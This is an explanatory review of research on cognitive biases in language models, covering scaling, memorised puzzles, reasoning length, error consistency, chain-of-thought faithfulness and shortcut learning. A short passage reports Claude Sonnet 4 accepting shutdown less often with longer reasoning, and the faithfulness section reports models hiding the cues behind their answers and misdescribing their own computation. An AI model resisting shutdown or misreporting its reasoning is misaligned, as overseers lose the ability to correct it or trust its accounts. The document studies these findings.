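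Larger models were not better at predicting how people gamble. One would expect them to be if imitation made models more human-like about gambles as they grew, so the result gives some support to the idea that post-training is responsible for the human-like preferences of models like Claude 3 Opus. The support is limited because a person's attitude to risk can vary from one session to the next, so a model might correctly predict that most people avoid risky gains and still be unable to predict what a particular participant will do.

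### Surveys of many biases

Each study so far covers a limited set of errors. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg et al., 2025) tested 20 models for 30 biases and found each bias in at least some of them. *The Bias is in the Details* (Knipper, Knipper et al., 2025) tested 45 models for eight biases. Many of those models belong to families that come in several sizes.

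Researchers worked with psychologists to write 220 scenarios, varied the details automatically, and collected more than 2.8 million answers. On average, the least biased model, OpenAI's o4-mini, gave a biased answer 17.8 per cent of the time, and the most biased, Qwen2.5-0.5B, 57.3 per cent. According to the abstract, larger size can reduce bias in 39.5 per cent of cases, which is exactly the gap between these two models in percentage points. But o4-mini is a reasoning model of undisclosed size from a different company, so the gap reflects much more than size.

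Comparisons within a model family are more informative. The table shows how often the Qwen2.5 models gave biased answers, calculated from the scores Knipper and colleagues report.

| Parameters | All eight biases | Anchoring | Framing | Representativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 57% | 44% | 70% | 57% |
| 1.5 billion | 54% | 44% | 87% | 53% |
| 3 billion | 41% | 44% | 65% | 50% |
| 7 billion | 39% | 42% | 64% | 53% |
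| 14 billion | 34% | 30% | 64% | 61% |
| 32 billion | 31% | 28% | 40% | 60% |
| 72 billion | 31% | 24% | 44% | 60% |

The average across eight biases fell by almost half and then stopped falling at 32 billion parameters, but the individual biases followed different patterns. Anchoring barely changed up to 7 billion parameters, then declined and was still declining at 72 billion. Framing bias first increased, then decreased. Representativeness, the habit of judging how likely something is by how well it fits a stereotype, did not improve.

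Knipper and colleagues conclude that the benefit of size diminishes beyond 32 billion parameters. But they estimate that only 56 per cent of the improvement came between 0.5 and 32 billion, so much of it came from larger models. In Meta's Llama 3.1, the share of biased answers also fell from 39 per cent at 8 billion parameters to 27 per cent at 70 billion. The plateau may occur only in some model families.

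The scores count irrelevant answers as not biased, so a small model that misunderstands the scenario can look resistant to bias, just as a small model could look truthful by saying nothing useful. The true improvement with size is therefore probably larger than the table suggests. The scoring may also explain why framing bias was lower at 0.5 billion parameters than at 1.5 billion.

A more basic problem with the representativeness scenarios is that they may penalize correct reasoning. In one, the model is told that one of two people is an electrician and the other a therapist, and has to say which is the therapist. One wears overalls and boots, and the other wears a shirt and dress trousers. Choosing the person in the shirt is scored as biased, on the assumption that both are equally likely to be the therapist. But electricians wear overalls more often than therapists do, so by Bayes' rule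 the clothes are evidence. If the other scenarios are similar, there is no reason to expect more capable models to score better.

The test of attitudes to risk has a similar problem. A model counts as biased if it prefers 100 coins for certain to a gamble with an 80 per cent chance of winning 200 coins and a 20 per cent chance of losing 50. The gamble is worth 150 coins on average, but a cautious person who maximises expected utility may still refuse it. A model can pass by calculating the average. That could be why this bias fell with size in the Qwen models, from 59 to 37 per cent, while Bini and colleagues found larger models less rational about preferences. They used pairs of gambles to test whether a model chooses consistently, and a model can't pass that test just by calculating the average payoff of one gamble.

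### Memorised puzzles

Error rates may also fall because the test questions, and often the answers, are in newer models' training data, a problem researchers call contamination. Suppose a model solves every puzzle that was in its training data and 60 per cent of the others. If half of the puzzles in a test were in the data, it will score 80 per cent. A newer model that reasons no better but was trained on nine tenths of them will score 96 per cent. The puzzles psychologists use to demonstrate biases are especially likely to be in training data, because they appear with their solutions in textbooks, popular books and many web pages.

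In June 2026, Avena and colleagues tested eight commercial models, each with and without written reasoning, on 50 standard probability exercises from a university textbook and 20 probability problems in which intuition tends to mislead. They reworded the well-known problems among the 20 to make them harder to recognise. Average accuracy was 96 per cent on the standard exercises and 59 per cent on the counterintuitive problems. ChatGPT 5.4 Thinking did best on the counterintuitive problems, with 84 per cent. Written reasoning generally made more difference on those problems than on the standard exercises.

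They also compared famous paradoxes with disguised versions of the same problems. The models solved the famous versions almost perfectly, except for Simpson's paradox. Performance on the disguised versions was more than 20 per cent lower on average.

One disguised problem reverses the answer to the Monty Hall problem, in which a car is behind one of three doors and a sheep is behind each of the others. The contestant picks a door, and the host, who knows where everything is, opens another door with a sheep behind it. In the original, the contestant wants the car and should switch to the remaining door, because the car is there two times out of three. In the new version, the contestant should keep the first door. The contestant wants one particular sheep, which belongs to a billionaire who will pay a great deal to get it back. The host doesn't know that this sheep is special, and he happens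 to reveal the ordinary one.

The contestant should now stay. There are three equally likely cases:

- If the contestant picked the billionaire's sheep, the host has to reveal the ordinary one.
- If the contestant picked the car, the host reveals the ordinary sheep half the time.
- If the contestant picked the ordinary sheep, the host can't reveal it.

The probability that the contestant already has the right door is therefore

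(1/3) / (1/3 + 1/6) = 2/3

Several models nevertheless recommended switching, which is the expert's answer to a different problem. People usually make a different error, thinking that switching makes no difference. Memorising the solution to a famous puzzle can thus replace a human bias with another kind of mistake, which a test for only human-like errors would miss.

These results probably give only a rough idea of the size of the problem. With only 20 counterintuitive problems, each one is worth five percentage points. A disguised problem may also be harder in itself, because the disguise makes it longer and adds distracting details. On the other hand, some of the stronger models named the original puzzle despite the disguise, so their scores on the disguised versions may still be too high.

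Greater skill at probability did not reliably protect models from bad suggestions either. Avena and colleagues added a user's wrong answer to the counterintuitive problems. The wrong answer alone reduced accuracy by a relative 11 per cent, and adding a plausible justification, taken from another model's failed attempt, increased the reduction to 34 per cent. Every model's accuracy fell, and some models that had done well without suggestions, such as DeepSeek V3.2, were among the most vulnerable.

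Contamination can't explain every result. Richardson and colleagues used software to generate problems set in invented worlds, so no model could have memorised the answers. More capable models did not solve these problems more often, although they did much better on the bat-and-ball puzzles. This contrast would be expected if memory accounts for part of the improvement on classic puzzles. But Hagendorff and colleagues also wrote new versions of their puzzles, and GPT-4 solved those, so it had learned at least a method that works on similar problems.

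For preferences, memory could even increase the bias. Kahneman and Tversky's gambles are among the best-known questions in economics, and a model that has read about them has learned both what most people choose and why that choice is inconsistent. When Bini and colleagues gave their models a summary of the findings and told them to avoid the mistakes it described, rational answers to the questions about gambles fell by about 29 per cent and human-like answers rose by about 20 per cent.

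## Whether longer reasoning reduces bias

Making a model larger doesn't reliably remove its biases, but a model of any size can use more computation on a question by writing out more reasoning before it answers. If this works like slow, deliberate thinking in people, dual-process theory predicts that more of it will weaken the biases that intuition produces. Researchers can isolate the effect of longer reasoning more easily than the effect of size, because they can lengthen a model's reasoning without changing the model.

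### A direct test

Kraishan tested the prediction on 30 short management scenarios, five for each of six biases. The biases were anchoring, framing, loss aversion (giving losses more weight than equal gains), escalation of commitment (persisting with a failing project because of what one has already put into it), confirmation bias (favouring evidence for what one already believes) and availability (judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind). At every reasoning setting, seven models from four developers answered each scenario ten times with the feature that should trigger the bias and ten times without it. The study collected 12,350 answers.

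Kraishan compared each reasoning model with a counterpart that answered without written reasoning. For Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1, the counterpart was the same model with reasoning switched off. DeepSeek-R1 and the Qwen3 reasoning model have no such setting, so their counterparts were related models, which may differ in other ways.

The bias score is the shift in the average answer as a fraction of the scale. Positive and negative scores can cancel out, so Kraishan also compared their absolute values.

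By that measure, the reasoning models were slightly more biased than their counterparts, by 0.031 on average. A difference at least this large would arise about 16 per cent of the time if reasoning had no effect (p = .157). The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from −0.010 to +0.074. Since the counterparts typically scored around 0.26, even its lower end would mean only about a 4 per cent reduction in bias.

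Random variation could explain some of the difference. If a model's answers typically vary by about one option between attempts, and it answers each version of an 11-option problem ten times, its average unsigned score would be about 0.04 even if it had no bias. If reasoning made answers more variable, it could raise this score without making the model more biased.

The signed scores differed greatly between biases. A positive score means that the models shifted in the same direction as people.

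| Bias | Average score | Models with the same sign | Reliable across the five scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | +0.163 | 7 of 7 | Yes |
| Framing | −0.336 | 7 of 7 | Yes |
| Loss aversion | −0.586 | 7 of 7 | No |
| Confirmation | −0.139 | 7 of 7 | No |
| Escalation of commitment | −0.070 | 7 of 7 | No |
| Availability | −0.035 | 6 of 7 | No |

Only anchoring shifted the models' answers in the same direction as people's. Framing also affected the models' answers, but in the opposite direction. An audit that compared only how sensitive models and people are to framing would have missed this difference.

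Kraishan suggests that a model that maximises expected value would be expected to produce this loss aversion score. But such a model should score zero if the two versions of a problem differ only in something irrelevant. If Kraishan's explanation is right, the versions must differ in something that matters to the choice, and the loss aversion score, the largest in the table, may not measure a bias.

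Kraishan also found that the scores did not fall reliably in any model as the number of reasoning tokens it actually used increased. The best evidence comes from Claude Haiku 4.5, whose reasoning ranged from none to several hundred tokens. The size of its scores stayed flat over that range, but its signed scores moved slightly further from the human direction.

A simple instruction may have reduced anchoring more than extra reasoning did. When Kraishan told the models to restate every number in the prompt before answering, anchoring fell in all five scenarios that tested it (p = .057). With only five scenarios, a test that just counts how many improved can't produce a p-value below .0625, however well the instruction works. The average reduction was only 0.015, less than a tenth of the anchoring score.

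The study's main weakness is that the models did little extra reasoning. GPT-5.1 used about 117 tokens, or fewer than 100 words, at every setting above zero, so its results only compare a little reasoning with none. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 often didn't keep to the limits, and no model averaged more than about 3,400 tokens on a scenario. The models were also well behind the most capable ones of late 2026. The results are good evidence that a few hundred words of reasoning don't remove anchoring. Much longer reasoning in a stronger model still might.

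The effect may depend on the bias. Kraishan notes that in the survey by Knipper and colleagues, two reasoning models were less affected by framing than other models but had no comparable advantage on the other biases.

### When longer reasoning makes answers worse

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, looked for tasks on which longer reasoning lowers accuracy. They tested nine reasoning models in two ways. In one, they requested different amounts of reasoning. In the other, they let the model decide how long to reason, collected five answers to each question, and compared those with shorter reasoning to those with longer reasoning.

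The simplest task was counting. The model reads that you have an apple and an orange, along with distracting details such as a 61 per cent probability that the apple is a Red Delicious, and must say how many fruits you have. The answer is always two. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85 and 90 per cent as its reasoning grew longer. When the distractors were pieces of code, it fell to about 80 per cent.

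The written reasoning suggests how this happens. The models tried to use everything in the prompt, considered the simple answer, and then went back to the distractors. The students in Tversky and Kahneman's multiplication experiment made a different mistake, because they had too little time to finish the calculation. Here the calculation was trivial, and extra time gave the models more opportunity to use information they should have ignored.

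Most of these distractors did not mislead OpenAI's o3, but it had trouble with questions that looked like famous puzzles. One question gave the probability that two people in a room share a birthday and asked how many rooms there were. The answer was one, but models often wrote that the problem resembled the birthday paradox and applied the complicated solution. When asked to use a given amount of reasoning, o3 did better on questions with more distractors, apparently because the puzzle was harder to recognise. The models that recommended switching doors in the altered Monty Hall problem made the same kind of mistake.

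Longer reasoning could also replace a good shortcut with a worse judgement. In another task, models predicted students' grades from their habits. Study hours were the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73 with actual grades. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, it relied less on study hours and more on sleep and stress, and its predictions became less accurate. This resembles cases where take-the-best predicts better than methods that use more cues. Other models showed mixed trends, and Qwen3-32B improved with more reasoning. When the prompt included 8 or 16 students with their actual grades, every model predicted better, and Claude Opus 4 kept relying on study hours however long it reasoned.

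The evidence is less clear for logic puzzles that involve working out who lives where from a list of clues. When models chose how long to reason, their longer attempts were less accurate. But a model that gets confused may both write more and answer wrongly, so the extra length may not have caused the errors. When the researchers requested a certain amount of reasoning, the pattern was irregular, with Claude Opus 4's accuracy rising, falling and then recovering. The same uncertainty about cause applies to the steepest decline in the counting task. With five distractors, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 70 per cent in its shortest answers to 30 per cent in its longest, but there was no similar fall when the researchers set the amount of reasoning. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on the counting task fell whether the model or the researchers set the amount, which makes it more likely that the longer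 reasoning caused the errors.

Longer reasoning can also change the attitudes a model expresses. As reasoning grew longer, the share of answers that accepted being switched off fell from 60 to 47 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4 and rose from 72 to 76 per cent for o3. Answers to most of the other safety questions showed no clear trend. Claude Sonnet 4's reasoning often included doubts about whether its apparent wish to continue was real or simulated, so the change is weak evidence about what the model would do.

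Gema and colleagues designed most of these tasks to make long reasoning fail, so the results don't measure how often it fails in ordinary use. On standard arithmetic tests, including one that adds irrelevant information, the models stayed accurate when they reasoned longer. Accuracy also declined little with longer reasoning on tasks from the Inverse Scaling Prize, where larger models had done worse than smaller ones.

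*Lost in the Noise* (2026) repeated the comparison of short and long answers on existing benchmarks. Without distractors, longer answers were more accurate on two of the benchmarks and less accurate on two others. After the researchers added misleading material, longer answers were less accurate on every benchmark and in every model. The models chose the length themselves, so confusion may also explain part of this result. Still, a model that searches the web or reads long documents will often encounter irrelevant material, so the counting task seems less artificial.

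### Do errors become less consistent?

A model can be wrong in the same way every time or in a different way each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how the balance between the two changes. They define error incoherence as the share of a model's error that is variance:

error incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

The measure is 1 for the earlier estimator that answers 80 or 120 when the truth is 100, because its average answer is right. It is 25/125, or 0.2, for the one that answers 105 or 115. The measure shows what kind of error a model makes but not how much.

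The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. They collected at least 30 answers to most questions. In every setting, error incoherence was higher on questions where the models reasoned longer or took more actions.

Errors can be highly incoherent even when a cognitive bias is strong, so this result doesn't show that longer reasoning replaces biases with random noise. For the science and general-knowledge questions, each attempt came with a different random set of solved examples. If an irrelevant feature of the examples reliably pulled the answer towards it, the effect would count as variance, as it does when a wheel of fortune shows a new number each time and pulls estimates towards that number.

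The rise could also come from harder questions, since models reason for longer on them. To control for this, Hägele and colleagues split the attempts at each question into a shorter and a longer half. Accuracy was similar in both halves, but the longer attempts had much higher error incoherence.

A critic on the forum LessWrong found this unconvincing. Some questions may have one answer that takes a few lines to justify and several others that take a long argument. On such questions, short attempts would agree with each other and long ones would not, because of the question itself. Dividing attempts by length can't rule out this explanation.

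The clearest result is that longer attempts are less consistent, but this doesn't imply that making a model think for longer would make its errors less consistent. Raising the reasoning budget, which is closer to an experiment than comparing attempts by length, improved accuracy on the science questions and slightly reduced error incoherence in every model except Claude Sonnet 4.

Averaging reduced inconsistency more predictably. The researchers took 320 answers from o4-mini to each science question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. As expected from theory, the variance fell in proportion to the size of the group and the bias stayed the same. If a model has a squared bias of 100 and a variance of 400, averaging 16 independent answers cuts the variance to 25 and the error incoherence from 0.8 to 0.2. Averaging would not reduce the effect of an anchor that is the same in every prompt,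 because that effect is part of the bias.

Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy general-knowledge questions. On the hardest questions, their errors were equally or less consistent, though this trend was noisy.

The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a program that searches for the lowest point of a mathematical function. The function has the form

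f(x) = ½(x − b)ᵀA(x − b)

where b is the lowest point and the matrix A makes the function up to 50 times as steeply curved in some directions as in others, like a long, narrow valley. Each network learned to predict the program's next step downhill, then had to find the way using only its own predictions. Larger networks got closer to the bottom, and their bias fell much faster than their variance. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the networks learned the right goal faster than they learned to pursue it reliably.

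In the LessWrong post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM objects to that reading. A small network that always gets stuck halfway down the valley has a large bias only because it is unable to continue, not because it has a different goal. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether a very capable AI would consistently pursue a goal its developers didn't intend.

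RobertM mainly objects to the word "incoherence", which suggests a confused agent. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would have an error incoherence of almost 1 but hardly ever make a mistake, while a broken model that always gives the same wrong answer would have an error incoherence of 0. RobertM also argues that the original abstract emphasised the cases in which larger models were less consistent, although most of the experiments on size found them as consistent as smaller models or more so.

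A member of the paper's team conceded that the term had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as more precise. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, who co-wrote the paper, apologised for sloppy parts of the accompanying blog post but defended the research. He argued that the measure describes what the remaining errors look like, regardless of how many there are. A highly capable model with little bias and more variance would at least be less likely to pursue the same wrong goal every time. He also disputed RobertM's count of the results on size, because the synthetic experiment and a survey of people's opinions both linked greater intelligence to less coherence.

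The survey is weak support because it records people's judgments of how coherent various animals, people, organisations and AI models are. On the meaning of the term, RobertM is right that error incoherence is a poor guide to how dangerous a model is, but Sohl-Dickstein's defence works for the narrower question of what kind of error remains. In the revised blog post, Hägele and colleagues describe the relationship between intelligence and error incoherence as inconsistent, and say their most robust finding is that variance dominates on long tasks.

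### Whether the written reasoning produces the answer

Longer reasoning can correct a bias only if the answer depends on the reasoning. A model might instead reach its answer some other way and then write a justification for it. Kraishan cites a 2023 study by Turpin and colleagues, which showed that a model's written reasoning can rationalise an answer that came from a cue the reasoning never mentions. In 2025, Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in reasoning models, which mentioned a hint in the prompt less than half the time when it had changed their answer.

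In a typical test, researchers ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with an added sentence such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C", where C is an option the model did not pick the first time. If the model switches to C, they check whether its reasoning mentions the professor. If the reasoning only gives arguments about the subject of the question, a reader could not tell that the professor's opinion changed the answer.

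The problem also occurs without such artificial hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found that models justified systematically biased answers to naturally worded questions without disclosing the bias. They also sometimes used plainly illogical steps to simplify a problem. Reasoning models were generally more faithful than other models, meaning that their written reasoning better reflected how they reached the answer, but they still had these problems.

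*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that written reasoning can be faithful even if it doesn't mention a hint that influenced the answer. For instance, the professor's opinion might lead a model to consider an argument for C that it would otherwise have missed, and this argument might then determine the answer. The written reasoning would omit where the argument came from but would still help produce the answer. The paper's experiments used fairly small models without special reasoning training, so they don't establish how often this happens in reasoning models.

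Researchers can also test whether a model's reasoning affects its answer by altering the reasoning. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which researchers cut Claude models' reasoning short, inserted mistakes into it or paraphrased it. If a model gives the same answer after researchers remove half of its reasoning, that half was probably unnecessary. *Lie to Me* also reviews a comparison in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than models without reasoning training, but that test only used hints that invite the model to agree with someone.

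Unfaithful reasoning could explain why longer reasoning did not reduce anchoring in Kraishan's study. If the anchor influences the answer before the model writes anything, and the reasoning only justifies that answer, then 600 tokens of reasoning will not reduce anchoring any more than 100 will. Kraishan measured only the answers, so the study can't confirm this. The model may instead use its reasoning to make the estimate, but start from the anchor without checking it.

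### Where longer reasoning removes errors

Longer reasoning clearly helps on many tasks. In *Towards Thinking-Optimal Scaling of Test-Time Compute for LLM Reasoning*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2025) describe it as established that longer reasoning significantly improves performance on complex reasoning tasks, although they warn that excessive length might do harm. Avena and colleagues found that written reasoning generally helped more on counterintuitive probability problems than on standard exercises, as dual-process theory predicts.

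For example, a model that has to answer the long multiplication in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment at once may guess too low, as the students did. If it writes out the steps, it gets 56, 336, 1,680, 6,720, 20,160 and finally 40,320. It can use each result in the next step, so it never has to guess the whole product.

Reasoning can also expose a wrong first answer. In the bat-and-ball problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. If a model first answers that the ball costs 10 cents, it can check this by working out that the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. That total is too high, so the model has to try again.

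The effect of reasoning depends on how often it corrects wrong first answers and how often it spoils right ones. Let p be the probability that the first answer is right, c the probability that reasoning corrects a wrong one, and d the probability that it overturns a right one. The accuracy after reasoning is

p(1 − d) + (1 − p)c

Suppose intuition solves a puzzle only 20 per cent of the time, and reasoning corrects 80 per cent of the wrong answers and spoils 5 per cent of the right ones. Accuracy rises from 20 to 83 per cent. Now suppose a model counts two fruits correctly 99 per cent of the time without reasoning, and reasoning corrects 90 per cent of the wrong answers but spoils 10 per cent of the right ones. Reasoning corrects a larger share of the mistakes than it did on the puzzle, but accuracy falls from 99 to 90 per cent because there were hardly any mistakes to correct.

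Judgement tasks differ because c is often close to zero. An estimate that 45 per cent of the UN's members are African countries doesn't contradict anything in the question, so a model that reworks the problem won't run into an error as it does with the bat and ball. It may just find more reasons why 45 is plausible. Training may widen the gap between the two kinds of task, since developers can more easily reward reasoning that reaches the right answer in mathematics than reasoning that produces a well-judged business estimate.

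The difference isn't absolute. Models' predictions improved when they could compare their judgements with the students' actual grades. A model could also test an estimate for anchoring by working out what it would have answered if the wheel had stopped at 10 instead of 65. Longer reasoning gives it room for this check, but the number it has already read may still affect the result.

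## Whether capable models replace shortcuts with general procedures

A right answer doesn't show how a model reached it. A child who says that 7 × 8 is 56 may know how to multiply or may have memorised the times tables, and you need a new problem, such as 17 × 18, to find out which. Similarly, a more capable model that stops making a mistake may have learned a general procedure, which works on every problem of that kind, or it may have learned more shortcuts that happen to cover the problems in the test. If it learned shortcuts, the mistake could return on unfamiliar problems.

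### Cues that stop working

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails under more challenging conditions. This is narrower than the everyday meaning because it excludes shortcuts that work everywhere.

One of their examples is a program that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and to predict pneumonia from how common it was there. If 80 per cent of the scans from one hospital show pneumonia, 5 per cent of those from another do, and each hospital supplies half of the scans, a program can be right 87.5 per cent of the time without looking at the lungs, by always answering "pneumonia" for the first hospital and never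 for the second.

The usual way of testing a program can't expose shortcuts, because developers split their data at random into a training set and a test set, so a cue that works in one also works in the other. Geirhos and colleagues illustrate this with pictures of stars and moons, in which the stars always appear at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. A network could tell them apart by shape, size or position and get a perfect score on similar pictures. A standard network learned to use position, and when the researchers moved the shapes around, it did no better than guessing.

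The network needed pictures in which position did not predict shape. Even a million more stars in the same two corners would not have helped, because they would have fit all three rules equally well.

### A network that learned the whole procedure

Some networks replace memorised answers with a general method. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to add numbers as if on a clock with 113 hours. On this clock, 100 + 20 is 7, because 120 is 7 more than 113. The networks trained on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers.

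At first, the networks memorised the training pairs, so they soon got every one right but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, their accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking".

By examining one network's parameters, Nanda and colleagues worked out the method it had learned:

1. It turns each number into an angle, so that the numbers from 0 to 112 lie around a circle.
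2. It combines the two angles with standard trigonometric formulas to get the angle for the sum. Going past a full turn brings it back to the start, just as on a clock.
3. It compares this angle with the angle of every possible answer and gives the highest score to the answer that matches.

The network does this on five circles at once, going around each at a different speed. Leaving aside how much weight each circle gets, the score for a possible answer c to the sum a + b is

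score(c) = Σ cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113)

where k, the speed, takes the values 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. One circle would barely be enough. For 100 + 20, the right answer, 7, scores 1 on the first circle, and the wrong answer 15 scores 0.998. Over all five circles, 7 scores 5 and 15 scores only about 1.4.

Removing these five frequencies from the network reduced its accuracy to chance, while removing all the others improved it slightly. These results are much stronger evidence of a general procedure than a high test score alone.

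The change was also less sudden than it looked, because the general method developed gradually while the network still relied on memorised answers. Test accuracy jumped only when weight decay, a training penalty on large parameters, removed what the network had memorised. Networks trained without such a penalty did not make this jump. If something similar happens with cognitive biases, a model could make progress towards a general method for a long time before its bias scores improved.

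The method is general only across the 113 numbers in the task, because the network treats each number as a separate symbol and could not add 114 to anything. Networks also do not all find the same method. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* analyses how training reliably produces circular representations from random starting values, but *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews earlier evidence that changing the training settings can produce a different mechanism for the same task.

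### How language models do arithmetic

Language models learn arithmetic along with everything else in their training text, and the result looks different. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four models, including the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3, as they answered short problems such as 226 − 68 without writing out steps. The researchers looked for the neurons (small units in the network whose activity varies with the input) that mattered most to the answers.

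In the smaller Llama model, about 200 neurons in each of the later layers were enough to get the answers right, and most of them followed a simple rule. One was active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and it made every number in that range a little more likely as the answer. No single rule like this can solve 226 − 68, but several together can. If a second rule favours results between 140 and 160 and a third favours results that end in 8, only 158 gets support from all three. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics".

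They tested the explanation by switching off all the neurons that followed a particular rule. On problems where the rule applied, accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points from 95 per cent, a larger drop than on other problems. Accuracy didn't fall to zero because other rules still supported the right answer.

In Pythia, a model whose developers published versions from throughout its training, the rules appeared early and gradually became more like the final set. The researchers found no sign that another method came before the rules or that a general one replaced them later. This may be partly because a language model is usually trained on most of its text only a few times, whereas the clock network was trained on the same few thousand sums thousands of times.

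Nikankin and colleagues chose the categories of rules themselves, so they could have missed a more unified method that people find hard to recognise. The models also process a number like 226 as a single token, while the arithmetic methods taught in school work on separate digits. A model that processes one digit at a time might learn something closer to those methods.

### One sum in two parts

*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) explains that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 along two paths at the same time.

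The first path makes a rough estimate, adding something near 36 to something near 60 to get a sum near 92. The second path is exact but uses only the last digits. The model seems to have memorised, as people do, that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The right answer, 95, is the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

When Anthropic asked the model how it had got 95, the model described the school method of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. It had apparently learned to explain addition from people's explanations, but to do addition in some other way.

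The last-digit rule was also useful outside explicit sums. Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's online research series, reports that the same component was active when the model predicted the year in a journal citation. The journal began in 1960 and the citation was to volume 36, so the model had to add 36 to 1959. When the researchers replaced the component with one for adding two numbers that end in 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. A memorised list of sums would not explain this, since nothing in the citation looks like an addition problem.

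Anthropic cautions that its tracing method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts, so the two paths may not fully explain how the model adds.

### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

A model can also predict almost perfectly without learning the principle behind its data. Johannes Kepler could predict where planets would be from the shape of their orbits. Isaac Newton later found a law that explained the orbits and much else besides. The gravitational force between two bodies is

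F = G × m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Doubling the distance cuts the force to a quarter.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a transformer trained to predict orbits would learn Newton's law of gravitation. They trained it on 10 million simulated sequences of planets orbiting a sun, and it learned to predict the planets' next positions with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. They then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet.

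This second task shows what the model learned from the first. If the model already kept track of masses and distances, it would need only a few examples to work out the force. But if it had learned only the shapes of orbits, it would have to fit those examples some other way, and would probably go wrong on new ones.

The transformer's force predictions were poor. The researchers used software to search for the formula that best described them in each of five samples of solar systems, and got five different formulas, all nonsensical. One depended only on a mass, not on distance. For comparison, they gave the same task to a simple program that received the true masses, positions and velocities. The software recovered Newton's law from that program's predictions every time.

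The failure to recover Newton's law is a firmer result than the five formulas, which don't prove that the transformer contained five laws of gravity. If the transformer's predictions were simply inaccurate, the software might have fitted a different formula to the errors in each sample.

The test seems fair, even though a planet's own mass has almost no effect on its orbit and predicting orbits therefore hardly required the transformer to learn about it. Vafa and colleagues gave the transformer two examples of the force from each solar system in the test, so only distance could account for changes in the force within a system. The transformer also failed when they trained it on pairs of bodies with similar masses.

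Networks that learned the board game Othello fell short in a similar way. Their preferred moves were almost always legal, but when researchers trained them to reconstruct the board, they often got it wrong. The wrong boards frequently allowed exactly the same moves as the true ones. Predicting moves had apparently taught the networks little about the board beyond what they needed to find a legal move.

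What transformers learned from predicting Othello moves was still useful for another task. After further training, a transformer that had first learned to predict moves could tell which player had more pieces 96 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent for one that started from scratch. It is therefore too simple to say that a model learns either a shortcut or a full understanding of the game.

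Vafa and colleagues also ran a small test on three reasoning models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received a planet's positions at 450 times and the force at ten of them, and had to predict the force at the rest. The models were not told that these values were forces. Most of their predictions were poor. Newton's law was certainly in their training data, so they probably failed to recognise that it applied. Stanovich and West gave a similar explanation for why intelligent people still show many biases.

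More data may not be enough to fix this. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) notes that the transformer failed after training on 20 billion tokens and calls the reason unclear. Vafa and colleagues cite a different kind of network that did recover the law of gravity from orbits, after its designers built Newton's laws of motion into it.

### When the right answer is improbable

A language model may also rely on a shortcut from pretraining even when a task has an exact procedure. McCoy and colleagues argued in *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) that because these models learn by predicting text, they should do better when the right answer is probable text, even on tasks where probability is irrelevant.

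Decoding a shift cipher is such a task. The sender replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet, so with a shift of 13, "stay here" becomes "fgnl urer". To decode the message, the recipient moves each letter back the same number of places, which works just as well if the message is nonsense.

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the tests on a preview version of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. It did much better than earlier models on many of the tasks, but its accuracy still depended on how probable the answer was. On shift ciphers, it correctly decoded 92 per cent of the most probable messages and 47 per cent of the least probable. It also tended to use more reasoning tokens when the answer was improbable.

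How common the task was mattered less. Earlier models were much better at common tasks, such as forming an acronym from the first letters of words, than at rare ones, such as forming it from the second letters. o1 scored 100 per cent on the first-letter task and 99.9 per cent on the second-letter task, although it used far more tokens on the latter. But a test that is too easy can miss a shortcut the model still uses. When the researchers made tasks harder, a gap reappeared, and o1 was better at sorting words that all began with "i" into alphabetical order than into reverse alphabetical order.

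McCoy and colleagues suggest two ways the effect could survive reasoning training. The model may drift towards probable text as it writes out its reasoning, or it may prefer a line of reasoning because it leads to a plausible answer. Relying on what is likely makes sense when reading bad handwriting, where the likely word is often right, but it is a mistake when decoding a cipher, which fully determines the message.

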